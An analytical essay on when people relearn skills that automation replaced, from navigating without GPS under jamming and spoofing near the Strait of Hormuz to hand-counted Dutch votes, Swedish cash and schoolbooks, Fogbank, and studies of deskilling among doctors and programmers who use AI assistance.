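GPS is one of four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Russia, China and the European Union run the others. *Position, Navigation, and Timing Weaponization in the Maritime Domain* (Zorri and Kessler, 2024) puts a GPS satellite's power at about 50 watts and its altitude at 12,550 miles (about 20,200 kilometres). Its signal is so faint at a ship that a transmitter of a few watts can block it. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if both transmitters radiated equally in all directions, the signal from a 5-watt jammer 20 kilometres away would be about 100,000 times as strong as the satellite's. GPS satellites aim their power at the earth, which narrows the gap, but the jammer's signal is still thousands of times stronger.

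Jamming leaves a crew without a position, which they soon notice. Spoofing is harder to detect because false signals replace the true ones and the display looks normal. Ramsey Faragher, who directs the Royal Institute of Navigation (RIN) in London, describes the usual sequence in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*. Powerful jamming first blocks the true satellite signals. The receiver then searches for anything similar and locks on to a false signal that is stronger than the noise. A half-mile error is more dangerous than a false position at an airport, which nobody on the bridge would believe. According to Shaw (2025) in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, the electronic chart shows the ship's position so precisely that mariners find it compelling even when they suspect an error.

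Several instruments on the bridge depend on the same satellite receiver. The electronic chart uses it to plot the ship's position. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps ships avoid collisions, broadcasts that position to every vessel nearby, so a spoofed ship also appears in the wrong place on other ships' screens. The distress radio system also needs satellite positions and timing. An officer who compares the chart with AIS may think he has an independent check when both contain the same error.

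The RIN surveyed 271 people, of whom 212 had experienced interference. It affected AIS for 75 per cent of respondents, electronic charts for 70 per cent and radar for 51 per cent, according to IFSMA's *eLORAN Alternative to GNSS*, which reproduces a British paper to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. The radar figure particularly concerned the RIN. Radar measures distance from its own echoes and should not need satellites, but the RIN suspects that some radar software uses satellite data.

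### From the Black Sea to the Strait of Hormuz

In June 2017 the tanker *Atria* was at anchor off the Russian port of Novorossiysk when its GPS placed it at an airport 20 nautical miles away. Receivers on at least two dozen other ships gave the same location, according to Zorri and Kessler. One master in the area that week managed well with older methods. He used radar to mark the bearing and distance of the coast on paper charts and switched his electronic chart to dead reckoning, according to Roper's *Good navigation practices*.

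Interference with satellite navigation became a major problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and both sides began to use drones heavily. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Asks Nations to Stop Jamming GPS, Citing Risk to Shipping* mentions the *Meghna Princess*, which ran aground in the Baltic in 2024. On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea while spoofing kept changing its reported position, and it stayed there for weeks. Baird Maritime's *Coastal states warn of growing maritime safety risks* reports that in January 2026 fourteen coastal states blamed Russia for the disturbances in the Baltic and called for crews trained to work through them.

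Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference and estimates their total cost at close to $100 million. Some of these links are less certain than he implies. The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025) says only that jamming is widely believed to have caused the *Antonia* grounding. A false position alone also shouldn't put a ship aground near a coast, where the crew can check it against radar and a depth sounder. If interference caused these accidents, the crews probably also failed to cross-check their position.

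The worst disruption began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, that within a day ships in the region appeared on their own displays to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian land. Some tankers turned back. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas exports, almost stopped as attacks continued and insurers withdrew cover.

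| Period and area | Reported interference | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026, Gulf region | More than 1,100 ships | Windward, a shipping intelligence firm |
| Start of the war to 3 March, Gulf region | 1,735 events affecting 655 ships | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| June 2026, Strait of Hormuz | 970 ships a day | Lee Willcox-Jones of Satellite Applications Catapult |
| July to September 2026, worldwide | 5,131 incidents a day | Windward |

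The first two rows cannot both be right unless the firms define interference differently. Willcox-Jones gave the June figure to a UK parliamentary hearing on satellite resilience, which The National covered. It far exceeds the strait's normal daily traffic, so it presumably includes some of the hundreds of ships waiting nearby. The National also reports that 98 per cent of the world's jamming events happen in the Gulf. That is hard to reconcile with Windward's count of 124,235 different vessels affected worldwide between July and September, because the Gulf has nowhere near that many ships. All the sources agree that the problem was very large, but none of the figures is precise.

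### What crews had to relearn

In May 2026 six shipping associations published joint advice for ships that might have to pass through the strait, BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). They told companies to plan for the "total unavailability – or unreliability" of satellite positioning for the whole transit. Before leaving, the bridge team should

- hold at least one drill in which they lose the satellite signal;
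- buy up-to-date paper charts, and confirm that the master and officers can plot on them;
- choose landmarks in advance and learn to recognise them on radar.

The associations advised crews to keep a continuous dead reckoning plot during the transit, watch the depth sounder and fix the ship's position frequently by radar. They also warned that attackers had put fake AIS ships near a vessel's course to make it turn.

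To fix a position by radar, an officer measures the distance to a headland, sets a pair of compasses to that distance on the chart's scale, and draws an arc around the headland. A second landmark gives a second arc, and the ship is where the two cross. A star sight uses the same geometry, but its circles are thousands of miles across instead of a few. A radar fix is much more accurate, so radar and landmarks are the more useful backup in the strait. A sextant is more useful in mid-ocean, but few people have reason to jam a merchant ship there.

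Many officers were probably out of practice. The Maritime Executive's *Erratic Traffic Poses Real Risks for Strait of Hormuz Transits* (2026) notes that plotting radar ranges on paper has fallen out of use, and the associations' request that companies check officers' proficiency suggests they did not take it for granted. Unlike an airline pilot, who cannot know when the autopilot will fail, a ship's crew knows roughly when it will enter the strait and can practise just before, so the skill has little time to fade. But a drill in open water is much easier than a transit through crowded, erratic traffic with a tired crew under threat of attack.

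Other authorities gave similar advice, and some went further. In October 2025, Qatar ordered vessels to stop sailing after what it called a technical fault in GPS, and two days later allowed them out in daylight. On 1 October 2026, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) issued Guidance Note 719. According to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026), the note encouraged shipowners, ports, yachtsmen and others to review their plans for losing satellite positioning. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* lists the methods the MCA wanted mariners to practise: radar, visual and celestial fixes, and dead reckoning.

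There is little evidence that crews followed this advice. The National reports that international shipping companies are telling captains to retrain in basic navigation, and that seafarers' training is giving more attention to signalling in Morse code by lamp. It names no company and gives no number of officers. The associations' guide and the MCA's note are advisory, and similar advice did little to change airlines' practice on hand flying. But shipowners have a stronger motive than airlines, because a crew that cannot navigate without satellites may lose the ship on its next voyage.

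### The international requirement

Merchant officers have to learn celestial navigation before they qualify. The international convention on seafarers' training, STCW, sets the minimum standard for their certificates. Its code requires watchkeeping officers on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more to be able to find the ship's position from celestial bodies and from landmarks. An IMO spokesperson, quoted in the 2021 article *What Happens to British Ships When Satellites Don't Work?*, said officers are expected to have "knowledge, understanding and proficiency in celestial navigation".

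The requirement is much weaker after an officer qualifies. Officers renew their certificates every five years, and most can do so by showing that they spent at least 12 of the previous 60 months at sea, even if they took no star sights in that time. The convention therefore requires officers to learn celestial navigation but not to keep practising it, which is roughly what the Naval Academy's critics wanted in 1998.

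Merchant officers who can no longer plot a position have therefore lost a skill they once passed an examination in. They needed some hours of practice rather than an equivalent of the Navy's rebuilt courses.

The IMO began a comprehensive review of the convention in 2022. The outcome may affect celestial navigation more than any guidance note, because merchant academies could drop the subject if students no longer needed it for a certificate.

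### The technical alternatives

Governments and shipowners could also restore positioning with better equipment, without retraining crews. The main British proposal is eLoran, a modern version of a radio navigation system that ships used before GPS. Transmitters on land send precisely timed pulses at a low frequency, and a receiver works out the ship's position from the arrival times of pulses from several stations. The signals are far stronger than a satellite's and have a wavelength of three kilometres, so a jammer would need a lot of power and a very large antenna.

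eLoran was still years away for the crews off Iran in 2026. The British government plans to cover England, Wales and the Channel by 2030, and the North Sea, Ireland and Scotland from 2032. The United States closed its older Loran network in 2010. Ships also need receivers, and the United Kingdom's paper to the IMO listed technical standards and a rule requiring ships to carry the equipment among the steps still to be taken.

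Shipowners can buy some protection sooner. The associations suggested controlled reception pattern antennas, which combine signals from several elements so that they pick up little from the jammer's direction. In October 2026 ClassNK, a Japanese body that sets technical standards for ships, revised its guidelines to cover equipment that detects jamming and spoofing and warns the crew. A warning is most useful against spoofing, because the officer then knows to stop trusting the display but still needs another way to find the ship's position.

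Inertial systems are another option, but they drift. According to the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*, a paper on military drones, the error grows with the square or the cube of the elapsed time, depending on the fault in the sensor. If it grows with the square, the error after four hours without a correction is sixteen times the error after one hour. The paper concludes that no single substitute works in all conditions. A study backed by the European Space Agency reached the same conclusion for shipping and proposed combining eLoran, radio ranging, radar and inertial dead reckoning in one receiver.

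The MCA argues for practising manual methods partly because it expects many of the alternatives to remain unavailable at scale in the near term. That is a good reason to practise now, but it gets weaker as the new equipment arrives. If eLoran works well in the 2030s, shipowners may let radar plotting lapse again, as they did when GPS worked well. The stronger long-term argument is that officers need an independent check on whatever system they use, because a receiver that combines several signals may also combine their errors.

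### Map, compass and the modern brigade

The parliamentary hearing also covered how an army would manage without satellites. Maj. Gen. Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, said British forces would always be prepared to fight without space, and soldiers still train with map and compass. Asked whether fighting that way would be efficient and effective, he replied, "No, is the simple answer," and explained that about 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space.

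Those systems probably include communications, missile targeting and logistics as well as navigation. A soldier with a map can work out where he is, but he cannot supply thousands of devices with their positions many times a second or keep their clocks synchronised. The brigade fights in a way that depends on signals no human skill can replace. Tedman once ran the command responsible for military space systems and may be inclined to stress their importance, but the number of devices makes his point hard to dismiss. Map reading is still useful, because a unit that can find its way without satellites can move, retreat or reach a meeting place, even if it fights much less well.

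A merchant ship is easier to run by hand because the crew mainly needs to know where the ship is and what is near it, which one officer can find out with a radar and a chart. Ports are more like the brigade. A British government assessment estimated the maritime cost of a seven-day satellite outage at about £1.5 billion, with £1.31 billion from port operations and £183 million from shipping. Retraining every ship's officer in the country would do little to reduce the port losses.

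## What set the reversals off, tested against skills that never came back

Merchant crews off Iran had the plainest reason of anyone to relearn an old skill, because their satellite receivers had stopped giving the right answer. The other groups acted while their machines still worked. The four main cases suggest four possible triggers:

- An adversary or an outage takes the machine away, or the people in charge expect this to happen. Jamming did it to merchant ships, and the US Navy feared it.
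- A visible disaster leads to an official finding of cause, as the crash near Buffalo did for airline training.
- One person is legally answerable for the result, as a ship's captain is for a grounding.
- A group makes a pact, so that nobody has to give up the machine alone. Parents did this with smartphones.

A reversal should also be easier when teachers and materials have survived and when practice is cheap.

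This list comes from the cases it is meant to explain, so it is bound to fit them reasonably well. Three other reversals and two skills that people never took up again make a fairer test.

### Ballots, schoolbooks and cash

The Netherlands reduced its reliance on machines in elections in two steps. In 2008 it stopped using voting machines and returned to paper ballots, which polling station staff counted by hand. Officials then typed the totals into a program called OSV, which added them up and passed on the results. In early 2017 a Dutch broadcaster asked security expert Sijmen Ruwhof to examine the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Minister Ditches Election Software Over Hacking Fears*. He found that someone could alter the figures in transit or load malicious software onto the computers, and that officials did not have to check the program's totals against the paper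 ones.

On 1 February, six weeks before a parliamentary election, the interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, decided that officials would add up the votes by hand. "No shadow of doubt can be allowed to hang over the result," he told parliament, as quoted in DW's *Dutch to hand-count election ballots* (2017). Officials were to report the results by telephone. An opposition party complained that he had been very late to recognise the problem, according to NL Times' *Hacking concerns result in Dutch election votes to be counted by hand* (2017).

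Ruwhof had found weaknesses but no attack. But American intelligence agencies had just accused Russia of interfering in the US election, so the weaknesses looked urgent. The trigger was therefore fear of an adversary, combined with a public demonstration by journalists that the machine could fail.

Wolf (2017), in *Can the Netherlands avoid a return to manual vote tallying*, proposed an alternative to hand tallying. Officials would keep the program but publish every polling station's result online, so that each municipality could check the figures against its own paper sheets and spot any tampering. Wolf, who advises governments on election technology, also worried that a hastily arranged manual count would introduce mistakes of its own. His proposal seems at least as good as Plasterk's, and it would have saved officials a long night of tallying by hand. Both depended on the paper sheets,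 which existed only because the polling stations had already gone back to counting by hand.

No such sudden alarm set off Sweden's return to printed schoolbooks. The government began paying schools to buy textbooks in 2023, with 685 million kronor that year and 658 million (about $70 million) the next, according to the Swedish Government's *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time* (2024). It aimed to provide one textbook per pupil per subject, dropped a proposed digital strategy for schools and kept the national tests for nine-year-olds on paper. Since July 2025, pupils have had a right to a staffed school library. Eurydice, a European network that describes national school systems, links this change to a "reading crisis".

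The government relied on a review by neuroscientists and paediatric experts, who concluded that heavy use of digital devices could harm attention and that print might be better for learning (The Daily Star's *Swedish schools turn back to paper amid worries over digital impact*). The chair of parliament's education committee told reporters that reading and writing had declined, especially among younger pupils (WNYC's *Sweden set to ban mobile phones in schools*). The government thought the change from print to screens was weakening pupils' skills, but pupils still did the reading themselves, so this case resembles the phone bans more than the sextant.

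Using cash is also more a practice than a skill, but people can lose it in much the same way. Cash accounts for about 4 per cent of in-store transactions in Sweden, according to Payment Expert (2026). In March 2026 the central bank, the Riksbank, advised households to keep 1,000 kronor (about €93) per adult at home in case of disruption, crisis or war, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Parliament then voted to make food shops and pharmacies accept cash from 1 July, and to make banks provide places to deposit it, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*.

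The duty on shops to accept cash applies only at staffed tills and to payments of up to roughly 6,000 kronor with no more than 25 coins, according to Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026). The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that a food retailer would refuse cash anyway, and that the law included no supervision or penalties.

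The supply of cash had also become fragile. In mid-2025 Bankomat, the company that runs the banks' cash machines, took over its own deliveries of notes. Between May and September up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service at times, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). A backup that few people use in normal times can fail even without an attack. The Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, has asked people to pay with notes and coins now and then so that shops see some demand, according to Cash Matters, a site that campaigns for cash. This is much like the advice to pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally.

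### Morse telegraphy and road maps

For most of the twentieth century, ships' radio officers sent distress calls in Morse code. By 1999 shipping had moved to a system that sends alerts by satellite and digital radio, and ships no longer needed a Morse operator. Satellite interference now affects that system too, yet no shipping authority seems to have proposed bringing back Morse by radio. Some seafarers' courses are giving more attention to Morse by signal lamp, but a lamp only reaches ships within sight.

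Reviving Morse telegraphy would add little, because a crew that loses its satellite link can still call for help by voice radio. Telegraphy also requires someone at the other end. A navigator can take a star sight even if no other ship has a sextant, but a lone telegraph operator would be calling coast stations that stopped listening decades ago. Shipping would need something like a pact to restore the skill, much as Sweden's law on cash has to bind both the shops that take the money and the banks that handle it. Sweden acted while some people still paid in cash, whereas telegraphy had lost nearly all its listeners by the time satellite jamming became common.

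Drivers could relearn map reading much more easily. Road atlases are still on sale, plenty of people can teach the skill, and practice costs almost nothing. But no country has organised a return to it, and since December 2017 most driving tests in Britain have required the candidate to follow a satnav. A driver whose satnav fails can follow road signs or ask for directions, and usually just arrives late. Few people seem to regret the change, and the American students who were asked about map apps valued them highly.

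### What the comparison does to the list

| Case | Outage or adversary | Disaster and official finding | Someone answerable | Pact or binding law | Teachers and cheap practice | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, star sights | Feared | No | Captain | No | Mostly outside the Navy | Teaching, patchy practice |
| Airlines, hand flying | No | Yes | Captain, airline | Training law | Teachers yes, simulators costly | Simulator practice |
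| Merchant crews, radar and paper charts | Yes | Groundings, cause uncertain | Captain | No | Yes | Advice to practise, uptake unknown |
| Smartphones | No | No | No | Yes | Little to teach | Partial withdrawal |
| Dutch vote totals | Feared | No | Minister, to parliament | No | Yes | Withdrawal |
| Swedish schoolbooks | No | No | No | Duty on schools | Yes | Practice |
| Nordic cash | Feared | No | No | Yes | Yes | Some protection of practice |
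| Morse telegraphy | Partial | No | Captain | No | Few | Nothing |
| Drivers' map reading | Brief | No | Driver | No | Yes | Nothing |

Legal responsibility does not distinguish the skills that returned from those that did not. Captains were responsible for their ships before the Navy stopped teaching the sextant, while it was not taught, and after teaching resumed. Drivers are responsible for their driving but have not gone back to maps. Responsibility can even discourage practice, as it does for airline captains, who avoid blame by leaving the autopilot on. It is better understood as a source of authority to use a skill than as a trigger for the skill's return. The captain of the *Essex* could let her navigator cross the Pacific by the stars because she had the authority to risk the ship.

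A threat does more to bring a skill back, but institutions can ignore it for years. Lin (2015) recalls in *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* that a 1997 exercise by the Joint Chiefs of Staff found serious weaknesses in American military networks. A Navy captain on their staff told Lin that, once back in command of a ship, he would start by drilling his cruiser without its electronics. The Naval Academy cut its celestial course the following year, and the Navy kept making cuts until 2006, although at least some of its officers understood the danger throughout. By 2011 jammers were cheaper and more common, but the Navy also needed senior officers who took the danger seriously enough to give up training time for it.

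Aviation is the only clear case in which a disaster with an official finding set off the reversal. The merchant groundings came closest, but crews were already losing their positions every day and would have needed the old methods even without the groundings.

The return to schoolbooks fits none of the triggers well. Parliament did put a duty on schools, but that was how the reversal was carried out, and nothing had forced the government to act. It acted because reading had slowly declined and ministers could blame a visible object in the classroom. Similarly, the figures on teenage depression mattered more than any single event in the movement against smartphones. A slow decline of this kind belongs on the list of triggers, at least for children, because schools test them regularly and adults decide for them. It would probably not have prompted a reversal for navigators, because nobody measured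 their skill.

Nine cases cannot show how often any trigger works. Seven were included because something came back, and for each of those there must be dozens of skills, such as using a slide rule or adding up a bill at the till, that disappeared without an organised attempt to save them. The table is more useful for ruling out explanations. Surviving teachers and cheap practice are not enough to bring a skill back, since drivers have both.

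### Fogbank and the price of waiting

When the Navy wanted the sextant back, it could borrow instructors from the merchant marine. The makers of American nuclear weapons had no such source of help when they needed Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. This case is not a reversal in the sense used here, because the factory had stopped making the material rather than automating the work, but it is unusually well documented.

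In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that contains a material called Fogbank. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how its staff made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and the only remaining part of the old factory was a small pilot plant.

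NNSA saw the risk and planned to build a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, it would experiment in the pilot plant. It also planned to consider a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency ran the pilot plant until 2003, then moved the money elsewhere for a while. It put off work on the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although it had already warned in a review of an earlier warhead that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

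In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. According to a later account from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead's nuclear components, the original ingredients contained an impurity that changed the structure of the material, and a later production step depended on that change. The new plant purified the ingredients more thoroughly, which made the product worse. Nobody had known the impurity mattered, so fuller records would not have been enough, but veterans might have helped because the original team had seen similar failures.

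The GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice during the delay. Some accounts give $92 million, but they seem to count the substitute twice. Neither figure includes the price of the new plant.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that its difficulties were normal in starting any complex process from scratch, though it conceded that the departures had made them worse. The Center read the GAO report as evidence of bad management, not missing expertise. The report gives that view some support, because the plant opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by about the same amount. But the late opening did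 so much harm because the staff had to use the new plant to relearn the process, and a team that already knew how to make Fogbank would have needed far less time there.

Secrecy probably made the loss worse. Celestial navigation survived the Navy's neglect because merchant officers and yachtsmen used it too. Civilians had no use for Fogbank and were not allowed to learn how to make it. An organisation that is the only user of a skill has to keep people who can teach it, or accept that recovering the skill may take years.

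### Pride, symbolism and politics

Most of these returns could be explained without the need for a backup. For the sextant, the obvious alternative is professional pride, which seems to have helped keep the skill alive at the merchant academies and among volunteers, so that the Navy had people who could help when it wanted the skill back. Pride seems less likely to have changed the Navy's mind, because proud navigators protested loudest in 1998 and lost. The Navy reversed its decision more than ten years later, when many of the protesters were dead or retired.

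Symbolism explains more. The Naval Academy's three hours of theory drew a great deal of news coverage but could not train a navigator. Sweden's cash law also looks partly symbolic if nobody enforces it. However, symbolism does not explain why the Navy gave ships' navigators 26 hours of instruction, out of public view, four years before that coverage. The distinction between symbolic and practical reasons hardly applies to the Dutch case, because an election has to convince the losers as well as produce the right total. A visible hand count can therefore be worth having even if the software was sound.

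Politics is the best explanation for Sweden's return to schoolbooks. Michigan Public's *Sweden set to ban mobile phones in schools* (2026) reports that a centre-right coalition has pursued the policy since 2023. The coalition presents it as a return to basics. Japan had access to the same research and has recently passed a law that makes digital textbooks official teaching material. If the evidence had been decisive, the two countries would probably not have moved in opposite directions. Politics also helped the phone bans, which were cheap and popular with adults. It explains little about star sights or radar plotting, because few voters care about them.

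These explanations and the triggers can both be true. Officials may keep a useful skill for poor reasons or drop one for sensible reasons, so their motives don't determine whether a backup is worth its cost.

### When a backup skill pays

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends, at least in money terms, on the chance *p* that the machine will fail seriously in a given year, the loss *L* if it fails and nobody has the skill, the share *r* of that loss that skilled people would avert, and the yearly cost *C* of keeping them skilled.

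Without the skill, the expected loss each year is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). The skill saves the difference, so it pays when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the break-even chance of an outage, which is *C* / (*L* × *r*).

A hypothetical fleet gives each of its 500 officers 26 hours of training a year at $100 an hour, so *C* is $1.3 million. If a serious outage would cost the fleet $1 billion in accidents and lost time, and officers who can navigate by hand would prevent a tenth of that loss, the skill would save $100 million per outage. The training would then break even if the chance of an outage were 1.3 per cent a year, or about one outage in 77 years. A fleet that expects to lose satellite navigation once in a generation should therefore pay for the training, even though most of its officers would never need it.

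The result depends heavily on *r*, which is also the term organisations are most likely to overestimate. Suppose the officers take the course once a year, never practise at sea, and lose half of what they learned every six and a half months. If *r* falls in proportion to their skill, it would average about 0.056 over the year instead of 0.1, and the break-even chance would rise to about 2.3 per cent. A short daily practice might cost less than a longer course and do more good.

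The skill should also get credit only for preventing losses that nothing else would prevent. If an inertial system can guide the ship for the first day, the sextant helps only after that. Likewise, cash prevents less of the loss if shoppers can use their cards when the network is down, though it would still help in a long power failure. The Riksbank has arranged with banks and shops for card payments to work offline for food, medicine and fuel, with a target date of July 2026.

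Even perfect manual skill may not prevent most of the damage when automation fails. In the British estimate for a week without satellites, most of the maritime loss came from ports, so retraining every ship's officer could not raise *r* above about 12 per cent.

The two skills that never came back fail the test for different reasons. For Morse telegraphy, *r* is close to zero, because voice radio already does the job and few stations would hear the call. For drivers, *L* is small. If a satnav failure delays a driver by half an hour once a year, it is not worth spending more than half an hour a year on maps to prevent that delay. People seem to have been right to give up both skills.

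The formula also helps explain how triggers work. Daily jamming made *p* impossible for shipowners to ignore. The Buffalo crash drew Congress's attention to *L*, although another such crash was about as likely the day after as the day before. A pact reduces *C* for each member because nobody has to quit alone. An organisation may have had a good case for a backup all along but act only when something forces it to look at one of these terms.

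The formula is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable yearly probability for a war in which an enemy jams GPS across an ocean. It also leaves out the possibility that the skill lowers *p*, since an enemy who knows that ships can manage without GPS has less reason to jam it. Managers may cut a backup that is worth having because the cost of keeping it appears in every budget, while the loss from not having it may fall on another department or on the public.

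If a threat is likely to come with some warning, an organisation can save money by keeping only a few teachers, a set of equipment and a small group who still practise, and training everyone else when the danger grows. Crews bound for the Strait of Hormuz, for example, could practise radar plotting days before they needed it. This works only if people can relearn the skill within the warning period, and with Fogbank about eight years passed between the start of the programme and the first refurbished warhead.

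### Competence returned, but control mostly did not

GPS and the autopilot remained the primary tools throughout. Navy ships still navigated by satellite, and even the *Essex* kept GPS running as a safeguard. Airline pilots practise hand flying in a simulator but still leave most of an ordinary flight to the autopilot. Merchant crews who plotted by radar in the strait did so because they could not trust their GPS receivers there, and they had good reason to return to them afterwards.

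Swedes were also asked to keep cash without giving up digital payment. In a survey reported in *Measures needed to reduce vulnerability and increase inclusion in the payments market* (Thedéen and Ritola, 2026), 91 per cent of respondents had used the payment app Swish in the past month, and cards were still the most common way to pay.

People who relearned these skills still left the job to the machine on a normal day. This was usually sensible, since a captain who preferred star sights to GPS every day would make her ship less safe. The training mainly enabled them to carry on when the machine stopped, and sometimes to notice when it was wrong. They had always had the formal right to overrule it, and the training made that right more useful.

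Dutch officials and schools were able to set a machine aside because they lost little by doing so. A country can wait a few extra hours for an election result, and pupils can manage a school day without a phone. The work that people took back was also easy, since officials could already add and pupils could already read a printed page. Navigation and flying are different in both respects, because the machine is much better at the routine work and the manual skill takes long practice to acquire.

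## Skill loss with AI assistance and the first organised responses, 2025 to 2026

Doctors, programmers and lawyers now use AI software to do parts of jobs that, like navigation and flying, take long practice to learn. Researchers began testing these professionals without the AI within a few years of its arrival, much sooner than they tested airline pilots without the autopilot. By late 2026 they had good evidence that beginners learn less when an AI gives them the answers. There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have, and most of it concerns one medical procedure.

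### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's thoroughness is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates mean fewer later cancers and deaths. Some hospitals now use software that draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp.

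Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies, by date, to be done with or without the software, according to an abstract from the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). Budzyń's team compared only colonoscopies done without it, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

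If the fall was real, disuse probably doesn't explain it. The doctors went on doing some colonoscopies without the software, and three months is short compared with the six and a half months it typically takes people to lose half the accuracy they gained in training. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing out polyps, and searched less thoroughly when they worked without it. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, and they might recover from it quickly.

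The study can't show that the software caused the fall. Budzyń's team compared two periods, so any other change between them could have lowered the rate, and the random assignment doesn't rule that out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the team did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. A study of this size could easily miss a fall in the detection of advanced growths, because they are rarer, but the number of adenomas found should have dropped if doctors were overlooking more of them.

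The Hospitalist reports that Budzyń's team was surprised to find a larger fall in centres with higher starting rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has just had three unusually good months will probably do worse in the next three, whether or not it has introduced AI.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The team recorded the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

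| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed between the start and the end. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make finding a polyp more likely. Pedersen's team had expected the gain to last, and the result also disappointed anyone who hoped the software would teach doctors to spot polyps better.

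The Norwegian trial had no control group, and the doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye. Three of the seven less experienced doctors each did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors is more reliable because they did more than 1,000 procedures in each phase. Their odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were plausibly between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than before. Budzyń's central estimate, from Polish data, was a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian data exclude a fall that large, at least for polyps of this size, but both sets of data are consistent with a smaller fall.

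Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. A study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish one, because it followed unassisted procedures while doctors also had the software. The doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years, but Pedersen's team cautions that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss.

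A lasting loss of skill after a few months of use therefore looks unlikely. Doctors may still lose some skill temporarily while they use the software, and most hospitals that buy it will presumably keep it. Their patients would be at risk mainly on days when the software is out of service.

### Learning with the answers at hand

The experiments on beginners are stronger because researchers decided at random who got the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then quizzed them on it. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), which gives the sample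 as 52 junior engineers, describes the AI group's score as 17 per cent lower.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, then, the developers who used AI learned a good deal less and saved almost no time. The gap in learning was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to look for this result.

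*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with paid online participants. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that already held the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty. The third experiment used reading questions.

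| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: chatbot group / others | Skipped: chatbot group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

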